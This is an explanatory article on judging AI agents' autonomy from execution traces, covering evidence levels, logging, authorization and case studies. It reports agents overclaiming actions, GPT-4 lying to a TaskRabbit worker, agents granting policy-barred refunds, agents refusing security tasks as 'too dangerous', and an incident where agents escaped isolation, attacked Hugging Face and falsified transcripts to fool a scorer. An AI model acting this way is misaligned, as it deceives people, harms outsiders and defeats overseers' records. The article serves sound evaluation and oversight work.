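# Evaluating the autonomous capabilities of AI agents from their execution traces

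## Agents, execution traces and autonomous capability

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, where the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. People use agents to write programs, run experiments, fill in forms and answer customers, and the jobs they hand over have grown from minutes of work to days. Evaluators try to find out how much of this work an agent can do by itself. They score the results and also read the execution trace, or trace, which is the ordered record of the agent's inputs, messages, actions and their results, along with any recorded changes to the systems it acted on. Much of the literature calls this a log or transcript.

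*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that most agent benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, report only pass or fail. These scores don't show why an agent passed or failed. An agent that passes a bug-fixing task may have worked out the fault or copied the repair from the project's stored history. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the software around it may have interfered.

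### From model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It can write the code for a web page, but it cannot save or publish the file. The scaffold is ordinary software wrapped around the model that lets it take such actions. It sends the model instructions, offers it tools, keeps a memory of earlier steps and decides when to stop. A tool is an external function, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives details such as the command to run or the address to open. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input.

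An agent needs permissions as well as tools. A permission is access or authority that a person or a system has granted, such as an account, a password, a budget or the right to publish. An agent may have a tool that can upload files to any server but lack a login for the server it needs. It can also have access without authority, since a password opens an account even if the owner doesn't want anything published.

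*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that operates autonomously towards goals, uses tools in a loop and determines for itself how to do the task. Kirgis and colleagues describe a system that plans and acts "with limited human input". Both definitions assume some autonomy, which is awkward when the aim is to measure how much autonomy a system has. It is safer to define an agent only as a model using tools in a loop, and to leave open how much it achieves without human help.

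### A trace of one small job

Suppose someone asks an agent to put a bakery's opening hours online. This is a modest job by current standards. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, can create a website and check that its features work. An invented trace of the job might run as follows.

| Entry | Produced by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Asks for a single page with the opening hours, live at the bakery's own web address, and supplies the login for the bakery's hosting account |
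| 2 | Scaffold | Adds standing instructions, a list of tools (a file editor and a command line) and a limit of 30 steps |
| 3 | Model | Writes a two-line plan and calls the file editor to create the page |
| 4 | Tool | Returns a message that the file now exists |
| 5 | Model | Calls the command line to upload the file to the hosting company's server, using the login |
| 6 | Outside system | The server rejects the upload, because the account's owner must first confirm the web address |
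| 7 | Person | Confirms the address through a link in an email and tells the agent to try again |
| 8 | Model | Calls the command line to upload the file again and, in the same message, reports that the page is live |

The second column shows that the model produced three of the eight entries, which a reader could miss by skimming the trace and concluding that the agent built and published a page. The hosting company's server, which neither the agent nor the evaluator controls, issued the rejection in entry 6, and the model received it through the command line. Entry 7 is an intervention, meaning any human act during a run that changes what happens next. Without it, the job would have stopped there.

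The trace also ends too early to include a reply to the second upload, which a good record would contain, so the only evidence that the page is live is the model's own report. Nobody has checked the environment state, which is the condition of the files, accounts, databases or websites that the agent acts on, to see what a visitor to the address would find. That check has to be independent of what the agent says.

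Kirgis and colleagues divide a trace into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts. In the bakery trace, these are entries 1 and 2, plus any standing instructions that the model's provider adds. Reconstructing exactly what the model saw can be hard, because the task author, the scaffold and the provider each contribute part of the input, and none of them necessarily has all of it.

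Execution is the loop itself, which here runs from entry 3 to the second upload. At each step the model revises a plan, takes an action or prepares an answer, often after some written reasoning. The results and error messages feed into the next step. A loop may last a handful of calls or run for thousands of steps with sub-agents or parallel branches. It ends when the agent decides it has finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

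The outputs are the final submission and its grading. The bakery trace has a submission (the report in entry 8) but no grading, since it records an ordinary job. To make it a test, an evaluator could add a small program that opens the address and searches for the hours. Other graders compare answers with a key, run tests on the agent's code or have a second language model judge the work. Kirgis and colleagues want the trace to include the grader's input, rubric and decision as well, because grading can also go wrong. For example, a program that searches for "7 am" will fail a correct page that has "07:00".

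A reader can see what skilled actions an agent took from the execution loop alone. To investigate suspected reward hacking, in which an agent gets a task scored as solved without solving it as intended, the reader also needs the full instructions. For example, if the agent had put the hours on a free site and sent the bakery's visitors there, only entry 1 would help the reader decide whether that was a sensible workaround or reward hacking.

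### Four questions about one run

An agent's autonomous capability is what it can bring about without human help during the run, given a stated set of tools and permissions. Whether an agent can publish a page, for example, is easy to confuse with whether it tends to do so when it has the choice, whether it had permission, and whether it did so in a particular run.

Dubois and colleagues distinguish an agent's capability from its tendencies, which they call propensity. An agent may be able to publish a page but always stop to ask the owner first. Permission depends on the people and systems around the agent, and it can change quickly even when the agent doesn't. Whether the page was published on a given occasion is the narrowest of the four questions, and a single trace can answer it if the record is complete and someone has checked the address.

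Agents with similar benchmark scores can differ widely in how often they take actions they are able but not authorized to take. In τ-Bench Airline, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow the airline's written policy. Kirgis and colleagues found that two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, scored about the same on pass^5, the estimated chance that an agent succeeds on a task in all of five independent attempts. But on 13 tasks in which the simulated customer had instructions to push for an exception to the policy, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant a credit, refund or upgrade that the policy ruled out. The exact ratio deserves some caution because 13 tasks is a small sample and a language model identified the violations.

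An agent's tendencies can also look like a lack of capability. Dubois and colleagues ran agents ten times on each of the 40 security challenges in the Cybench benchmark. The agents had a command line, a Python interpreter and up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per attempt. The scores were lower than the researchers expected. When they read some of the low-scoring runs, they found that agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or given up halfway, so the low scores partly reflected what the agents were willing to do.

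### What one success or one failure shows

One genuine success shows that an agent can do a task under the conditions of that run, but not that it will succeed again. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it succeeds on all of *k* attempts with probability *p*^*k*. At *p* = 0.7, it has a 17% chance of succeeding on all five of five attempts. Even an unbroken streak of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, since an agent with a true success rate of only 61% will succeed six times in a row about one time in twenty.

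METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, normally runs an agent six times on each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* expresses ability as a 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR's fitted curve gives the agent an even chance of success. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This split can't be seen in the average success rate, and a single run of a task isn't enough to tell which group the task belongs to.

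Failures have more possible causes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 security tasks by agents built on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts. Another triggered the model provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Several often gave up on hard tasks, and two made a tool call in fewer than half of their turns although their instructions required one every turn. The institute adds that bugs in the test can cause failures, and that a pass rate does not show what the same model would do after better elicitation. Elicitation is the effort that evaluators put into prompts, tools and budget so that a test shows what a model can do.

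Repeating a run reduces uncertainty due to chance, but it doesn't remove an obstacle that every attempt meets. Six failures in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 40%, and more attempts would narrow that range. But if nobody had confirmed the bakery's address, a hundred runs would all have ended at entry 6, and their failures would have been evidence about the hosting company's rules rather than the agent's capability.

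### Longer tasks and higher stakes

The tasks that AI models can finish have become much longer than GPT-5's two hours. METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models still fell short of people on work that calls for judgement and has no checkable answer.

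A week-long task in this sense is one that would take a human expert a week. The agent need not have worked alone for a week, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A tenfold increase in task length also does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

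People already base decisions on measurements of AI capabilities. Kirgis and colleagues observe that benchmark scores shape choices about release, funding and deployment. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it judged that further development would pose low risk from the threats it considered, if trends held. It based this judgment on the time horizon extrapolated over six months, a reading of the model's reasoning, and statements from OpenAI about matters such as training and elicitation.

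Safety thresholds can depend more directly on autonomy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets it when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating the research rather than to more computing power or other inputs. The second condition requires someone to judge how much of the work the AI systems did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses this question, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic has said that it "may imminently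 meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thinks Anthropic has probably crossed it already.

Public claims need the same care. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cites OpenAI's own data on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. More than half of the successful ones had needed at least one human intervention, and so were not completed autonomously. By November, OpenAI was reporting that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Results varied widely with the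 kind of work. The agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of a trained model.

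## Breaking a claim of autonomy into steps that can be checked

Two people could read the bakery trace and disagree about whether the agent put the page online by itself, since one might count the owner's click on the confirmation link as help and the other might consider it a formality. They can't settle this from the trace, because "by itself" doesn't specify what help is ruled out.

### Writing the claim down first

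Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts a rule from professional auditing, which is to agree on what would count as evidence before looking at any. A claim about an agent becomes checkable once its author names the policy it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it (and who writes them), and the rule for reaching a verdict. Zhao gives the example of a firm claiming that "a person approves every external email". The rewritten claim covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, under version 3 of a named policy. It is much narrower, but an outsider can test it.

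For a claim of autonomy, the list should include the outcome, the starting conditions, the tools, the permissions, the human help allowed and the number of attempts. The bakery claim might then read as follows. The agent starts with a web address that has no page and a working hosting account. It has a file editor, a command line, the account's login and 30 steps. In a single attempt, with no human help after the first instruction, it publishes a page at the bakery's address with the correct opening hours. The evaluator checks the result by opening the address on another computer.

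The tools belong in the claim because evaluators never test a model alone. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) evaluates a configuration of a model, its loop and its declared tools. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but the agent still has to set up the right sum and use the answer properly. Human help needs to be listed separately, because giving an agent more tools doesn't make it more independent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates agency, which depends on what an agent's tools let it do, from autonomy, which is how far its designers meant it to work without its user. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy than one that works alone with only a calculator.

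Zhao allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. Entry 7 of the bakery trace, where the owner confirms the address, contradicts the strict claim, regardless of what a visitor to the address would see. If the evaluator had allowed the owner to confirm the address, the claim would be undecidable, since nobody opened the page. The evaluator has to decide what help to permit before reading the trace, because afterwards it is tempting to permit whatever help the agent got.

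### Six levels of evidence

Evidence that an agent did something can be sorted into six levels. The trace's evidence that the agent uploaded the bakery's page reaches only the third level.

| Level | Evidence | In the bakery trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent says that it will act | The plan in entry 3 |
| 2 | The agent says that it has acted | The report in entry 8 that the page is live |
| 3 | The model issued a tool call | The upload commands in entries 5 and 8 |
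| 4 | The tool reported success | Missing: the server rejected the first upload, and the trace ends before any reply to the second |
| 5 | The outside system changed | Missing: nobody opened the address |
| 6 | The change came from that call and not from another cause | Missing: nobody matched a live page to the second upload |

The model reported success in the same message as the second upload command, so it can't have based the report on the server's reply.

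*VeriCUA* (2026), a paper on checking agents that operate computers, similarly distinguishes "asserted" from "attested" evidence. An agent's account of its actions and reasoning is asserted, while the contents of a file or database read from the machine are attested. A screenshot is attested if it captures the screen after the action took effect, but only asserted if it was taken before the action.

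**From plan to report.** An agent may drop its plan, run out of steps or do something else. The plan and the report can also refer to different things. For example, an agent that planned to publish a page at the bakery's own web address could put it on a free site and truthfully report that "the page is live."

**From report to tool call.** Agents sometimes report actions they never took. Researchers measure this by comparing the reports with the agents' tool records, as in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Under the annotation guide for *HINTBench* (2026), people who label traces judge an action and the later report of it separately. Suppose an agent with read-only access to a document tries to edit the title, gets a permission error and then says that it has changed the title. The labelers would count the attempted edit as one fault and the false report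 as another.

**From tool call to success message.** The scaffold has to parse the model's request, allow it and send it on, and any of these steps can fail. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) describes Praxa, a control system for agents that denies or admits each proposed action. Praxa dispatches the admitted actions, and each ends up verified, failed or uncertain. An action is uncertain if, for example, the connection drops after the server has received a file. The agent then gets an error even though the page may be live.

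A tool call can change an outside system without reporting success, and an agent that simply retries may repeat the change. In tests with an invoice-recording task, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents usually reached the right result anyway, but that checking before a retry reduced duplicate entries. Some *AGIBenchmark* tasks also give the agent an inconclusive reply. The scorer can then check whether the agent finished the task correctly, whether it duplicated the change and whether its report was true.

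**From success message to real change.** A success message covers only what the tool checked. An upload program may correctly report that it transferred a file, even if the file went into a folder that the web server doesn't publish. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) calls this a silent failure, where an action takes effect on the wrong target without warning. In a clean failure, the system refuses the action or the action doesn't apply, and the agent has a chance to recover.

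Which change the evaluator checks also matters. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent booking travel. The agent said it could see a reservation page, although it had not taken the snapshot needed to see the page. It then created two real calendar events with flight times and a "confirmed" status, and told the user that the booking was complete. An evaluator who opened the calendar would have found a real change, but no evidence of a booking.

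**From change to cause.** Even if the bakery's page is live and correct, the agent may not have put it there. The owner has the same login and could have pasted the text into the hosting company's editor. Zhao constructs a similar case in which a mail gateway records four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, an entry may be missing from the log, or a person may have used the account. Identifying the sender requires another record.

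The evaluator can avoid much of this doubt by opening the address before the run to confirm that it is empty, giving the agent an account that nobody else uses, and asking it to include a random string on the page. In another of Zhao's examples, an authorization server records a person's approval of an email at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway records its delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and the attachment's digital fingerprint match in the logs of the agent, the server and the gateway. This match is strong evidence because three different systems wrote the logs.

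This kind of match shows which call produced the change, but not which earlier steps the agent needed. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes what happened in a run from what influenced the outcome. An evaluator can test whether the result depended on a particular tool or hint by rerunning the task without it (an ablation).

### Following the chain backwards

Evaluators also need to know who set the goal, who supplied the account and who chose the method. In the bakery job, a person set the goal, chose the address and supplied the login. The scaffold provided a command line, and the model designed the page and chose how to upload it. If an evaluator verified every later step, the trace would support the claim that the agent published the page, but not that it decided to publish anything.

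Longer chains are harder to follow. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes an agent that hands a task to a second agent, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The log contains the second agent's call but doesn't record that the first agent started the task, so a reader could easily think the second agent started it. In another example from the paper, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it and a person approves the new version. If the log has only the final email, the reader can't see the blocked attempt or the human approval.

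Permissions can be equally hard to trace. In one of Zhao's cases, an agent's chat window showed that a user had confirmed an email, but the firm's authorization server had no matching approval. The confirmation showed only that someone had clicked a button while using that account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

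### The TaskRabbit test of GPT-4

In 2023, many people heard that GPT-4 had hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The story came from tests by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. OpenAI had given ARC early access to GPT-4 to find out whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help.

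OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model's safety report, summarizes one test in a few lines. GPT-4 messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs, and asks for help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asks whether it is a robot. The model reasons that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse, then replies that it has a vision impairment. The summary ends with the sentence "The human then provides the results."

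ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* published most of the trace, which makes it possible to say who did what.

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Set the task of hiring a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid CAPTCHA-solving service | ARC, in the prompt |
| Supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name, an email account and a debit card with $250 | ARC |
| Wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker | GPT-4 |
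| Typed, clicked and took screenshots in the browser | A researcher, following GPT-4's written commands |
| Opened the 2Captcha account | The worker, according to the worker's own message |
| Thought of going back to the worker when a CAPTCHA blocked the login | The researcher |
| Wrote the request for help with the CAPTCHA | GPT-4 |
| Claimed to have a vision impairment | GPT-4 |
| Worked out answers to two CAPTCHAs | The worker |
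| Logged in to 2Captcha | Nobody: the second CAPTCHA had timed out |

A researcher operated the browser because ARC had not yet built a browsing tool, and was "fairly forgiving" when GPT-4's commands were ambiguous. The researcher intervened more heavily at the login page, where GPT-4 had written that it would delegate the CAPTCHA to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced this with a statement that the TaskRabbit worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and GPT-4 continued from there.

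ARC Evals allowed this kind of help when an agent was stuck for seemingly trivial reasons, because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond the models' reach. It had dropped the practice by the time of *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), where people intervened only to get past a model's refusals.

The trace supports some parts of the story better than others. A worker was certainly hired, since TaskRabbit confirmed the booking and the worker replied and did the job. But the idea of hiring someone came from ARC's prompt, and a researcher did the clicking. The evidence that the 2Captcha account existed is weaker, because it rests on the worker's message and the agent never managed to log in. The claim that GPT-4 got past the CAPTCHA with human help fails at level 5, because the worker supplied answers but the site never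 let the agent in.

The evidence that GPT-4 acted autonomously is strongest for the lie. The model wrote both the reasoning and the reply, and the researcher's earlier hint didn't mention deception. However, ARC had given the model a false name to use, so the setup already involved some pretence.

OpenAI's summary left out the instruction to hire someone, the hand-operated browser, the hint and the failed login, so readers who saw only the summary could not judge how autonomous the agent had been. Vice quoted the summary in its report. Other retellings added errors. Gizmodo reported in *ChatGPT Can Lie on TaskRabbit* that GPT-4 posed as a blind worker and received a code by text message, but GPT-4 was the customer and the answers came through TaskRabbit's chat. Futurism reported that the model "was prompted" not to reveal it was a robot, which shifted responsibility for the lie to the testers.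 OpenAI had written only that the model was prompted to reason out loud.

### How much proof each kind of claim needs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that the standard of proof for an analysis depends on its purpose. A few confirmed incidents may be enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes databases. Showing that a behaviour makes success more likely requires limiting both missed cases and false alarms. Kirgis and colleagues also advise against making causal claims without an experimental or similar design.

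One verified success is enough to show that an agent can do a task under stated conditions. Showing that nobody helped is harder, because the evidence has to cover everything people did during the run. Zhao proves a related result for claims about policy. If two histories have identical agent logs, but the agent broke the rules in one of them without leaving a record, any verdict based on the log alone must be the same for both. The log alone therefore can't justify the verdict "supported". The same reasoning applies if an engineer repairs a server during a run and the trace doesn't include the repair. ARC's account is useful partly because the researchers marked their own text in a different colour from the model's.

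Measuring how often an agent succeeds or fails requires many runs and a clear statement of what was counted. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents on computer-aided design. Of 156 single-step attempts, 22 (14.1%) were silent failures, in which the agent produced a valid shape and said it had finished, but the shape failed at least one check against what the task asked for.

The 95% confidence interval for this rate runs from 5.8% to 24.4%. This accounts for repeated attempts at the same tasks, which tend to succeed or fail together. Treating all attempts as independent would give a narrower interval, from 9.5% to 20.4%. Adding attempts at new tasks would reduce the uncertainty more than adding the same number of repeats.

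The failure rate also depends on the choice of denominator. The agents said they had finished in 153 of the 156 attempts, but only 64.1% of those results passed. In the same runs, the silent failure rate was 14%, while 36% of completion claims were wrong. The second rate is higher because it also includes results with more obvious faults, such as an invalid shape.

The hardest claim to support is that a model can't do something. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out the best the model can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) likewise says that such a claim is "only as good as the effort spent asking".

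More attempts with the same setup don't solve this problem, because a better prompt, an extra tool or a larger budget could still change the result completely. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain agent tasks.

OpenAI concluded from ARC's tests that the versions of GPT-4 they covered were "ineffective" at autonomous replication, but it called the experiments preliminary. ARC had not been able to fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for the task, and had not tested the final version, which could handle longer inputs. Input length had been one of the limits on the earlier versions. In the TaskRabbit run, the agent had received a warning from the scaffold that it was about to run out of room for text. OpenAI said that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final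 model and do its own fine-tuning.

How much a missed capability matters depends on the risk. To assess misuse, evaluators need to find only what human users could get the model to do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that an AI system acting on its own against its developers' wishes might use abilities that no evaluator had managed to bring out.

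## Recording a run and checking that the record is complete

Readers can correct the TaskRabbit story only because ARC kept a record of what its researcher did. Before a run starts, an evaluator has to decide what to record, because much of the evidence disappears afterwards. The scaffold deletes the machine the agent worked on, passwords expire, and other people edit the pages the agent changed.

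### What the record has to contain

| What to record | What it lets a reader find out |
|---|---|
| Full instructions, including any that the scaffold or the model's provider added | Whether the agent chose a method or followed an order |
| Exact versions of the model and scaffold, with settings such as the step limit | Whether two runs tested the same system |
| The name, description and options of each tool, as the model received them | Whether the agent ignored a tool or never had it |
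| Permissions in force, and any change to them during the run | Whether a failure reflects a lack of skill or a lack of access |
| Every tool call, with its arguments and its result | What the agent asked for, and what it knew when it took the next step |
| A time for each entry | In what order events on different machines happened |
| Every human input, including help given outside the chat | How much of the work people did |
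| Every sub-agent, with a link to the agent that started it | Where a chain of actions began |
| The environment state before and after the run | What changed, and what was already there |
| The grader's input, rubric and decision | Whether the score fits the work |

A provider can update a model without changing its name, so two runs a month apart may test different systems. A reader needs a dated version number to notice the change. Some scaffolds also shorten long tool results before passing them to the model, so a good record keeps both the full result and the shortened one. With only the full result, a reader might think the agent overlooked an explanation of an error in line 900 of a server's reply, when the model received only the first 200 lines.

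Logging software easily misses human help, because people often give that help outside the system it records. The scaffold recorded the bakery owner's confirmation only because someone then told the agent to try again. Evaluators who want to claim that nobody helped the agent need to keep their own log of what staff did during the run.

### Records from the agent's software and from outside systems

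Most traces are agent-side records, in which the scaffold logs each request from the model and each result it returns to the model. The systems that the agent acts on also keep system-side records, such as a web server's list of uploads, a bank's list of payments or an operating system's list of the programs it has started.

The bakery's agent-side record contains the agent's plan, its upload commands and its report that the page is live. The hosting company's record would show which account connected and when, which file it uploaded, and how the server responded to the second upload. It would not show why the agent chose that file, or any command that failed before reaching the server.

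The two records differ more when a single tool call does many things. An agent can write a program and run it with one command, and the program can change hundreds of files or contact other machines. The agent-side record contains the call and whatever the program printed. To see the rest, an evaluator has to connect the call to the programs it started, the files it changed and the network connections it opened.

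*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a security test that records events on both the agent's side and the system's side. Agents use real tools on inboxes, web pages and virtual financial accounts prepared for the test, and hidden attacks reach them through channels such as an email or a compromised add-on. According to the paper's own comparison, none of seven earlier agent-security benchmarks collected a system-side record of the run. Li and colleagues argue that this record matters because an agent does harm through its side effects, including changed files, transactions and messages to outsiders, which its final reply may not mention.

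AgentCanary separately scores whether the outcome was safe, whether the agent recognized the attack, and whether it did the user's task. In tests of twelve models, agents that reached a safe outcome often hadn't recognized the attack. A system-side record of those runs would show only that nothing bad had happened, so an evaluator also needs the agent's messages to tell whether it noticed the danger or was lucky.

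A system-side record is independent evidence only if the agent can't change it. In October 2026, METR urged developers to treat the tools that record and display agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. In practice, this means copying each entry, as it arrives, to a machine where the agent has no account.

### Why a trace rarely shows who authorized an action

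Entry 1 of the bakery trace contains a request and a working login. It doesn't show whether the person who typed the request owns the bakery, works there or found the password. The scaffold labels every message from that account as coming from the user, and the hosting company's server checks only the password, so the trace and the server's records would look the same whether or not the owner had agreed to the request.

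Evidence of authorization has to come from the person or system with the power to grant it. A useful entry records who approved the action, exactly what they approved, when they approved it and when the approval expires. The exact action matters because, for example, an owner who approves a page of opening hours hasn't approved a page of new prices. If the entry includes a hash of the approved file, an evaluator can also tell whether the agent changed the file afterwards.

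### How to check a record

The check begins by matching tool calls in the trace to outside records, in both directions. If a call has no matching entry in the server's log, it may have failed before reaching the server, or the log may be incomplete. Checking only from the trace to the log misses server entries that have no matching call, like the fourth email in Zhao's example.

The evaluator then looks for breaks in the trace, such as skipped step numbers, results with no matching call, long periods with no entries, or a missing final answer. Resets are harder to spot. If the scaffold restarts the agent's machine from an earlier saved state, the trace may lose the steps taken since that state was saved, and the agent may lose its memory of them. The restart does not undo any messages the agent sent or files it uploaded during those steps.

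Clocks on different machines often disagree. Suppose the scaffold's log records an upload leaving at 14:20:50 and the server's log records it arriving at 14:20:10. A file can't arrive 40 seconds before it leaves, so at least one clock is wrong. The evaluator can compare the two logs' timestamps for several events to see whether the difference is constant or grows during the run. If it is constant, a simple correction is enough.

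When a trace is too long to check in full, evaluators can test its accuracy by looking up a random sample of its entries in outside records. To test whether the trace is complete, they can sample entries from the outside records and look for them in the trace. Even if 100 random entries all pass, the true error rate could still be about 3%, because a record with that many errors would pass such a test about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Evaluators need to check each entry that decides the claim, such as the upload that published the page.

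### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examine the evidence at its offices. They describe their findings and how far they trust them in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

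The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which are agent-side records, and a copy of the main board, which is a system-side record. The copy held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Grouping the fragments gave a total of over 70,000 messages and files. A separate count from the transcripts gave about 110,000 messages. The investigators think this is too high, partly because of duplicates but more because it includes messages that agents tried and failed to post.

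The investigators made three two-day visits to the site. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon received about 200 more. They received the full copy of the board late on the last day of the first visit, and wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

During the second visit, the investigators tested how much of the activity the transcripts covered and found that they covered only a minority of it. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at roughly 30%. The share was low partly because OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for contact with the board, some of which the investigators already had.

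The larger set changed the investigators' findings as well as their confidence in them. They had thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of a joint project, but learned that it was an agent's name. They also discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

**Reconstructing the times.** The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't feasibly reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. They spread the messages between two such moments evenly. If message *a* has the known time *t*ₐ and message *b* has the known time *t*_b, message *i* between them gets

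*t*ᵢ = *t*ₐ + (*i* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*) × (*t*_b − *t*ₐ).

For example, if message 100 has a timestamp of 10:00 and message 120 has one of 10:10, message 110 gets an estimated time of 10:05. This estimate will be wrong if the agent spent eight of the ten minutes waiting for one command.

To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covers times with close neighbours, which are easier to estimate. OpenAI also retrieved the true times of 20 actions. The ten times that the investigators had read from the transcripts were accurate to within seconds, and the ten they had estimated were accurate to within a few minutes. The timeline is therefore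 accurate enough to show on which day the attack grew, but not to establish that one agent acted a minute before another.

**Three estimates of coverage.** The report gives three percentages for how complete the evidence is, and they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Well over 95% | Share of activity on the board that came from agents whose transcripts the investigators had | They identified the agent behind 99 of 100 sampled messages |
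| A bit over 90% | Share of activity on the board that the transcripts actually contain | They found the exact action behind 93 of the same 100 messages |
| At least 95% | Share of the agents' unsanctioned communication through one internal OpenAI system that the copy of the board contains | OpenAI's estimate, which the investigators found plausible but did not check carefully |

The first two differ because some of the agents' transcripts were incomplete. Six of the sampled messages came from agents in the set, but the investigators couldn't find the actions that produced them, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a reset had removed that part. A separate method suggested that resets had erased 3–4% of these agents' activity after they reached the board, which is consistent with this difference.

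With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 95% to almost 100% for the first estimate, and from about 86% to 97% for the second. The sample came from the board and left out files, so neither estimate measures how much of the agents' other work the transcripts contain. Agents also exchanged some material outside the internal system, although the investigators think this was a small minority.

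At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, where the recorded command or output differed from what had happened. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. Their search missed at least one case they knew of, so the true share is probably higher.

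The investigators couldn't rule out larger falsifications that left no sign. They think these are unlikely because they would have expected to see cases of intermediate severity too. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on the same transcripts that are in doubt. A stronger test would compare the recorded commands with system-side records of what the machines ran. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, although they could ask for more data.

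Agents may have altered the board before OpenAI copied it. They had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board by 19 July, and OpenAI made the copy on 20 July. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed, and they judged it unlikely that the copy had changed much.

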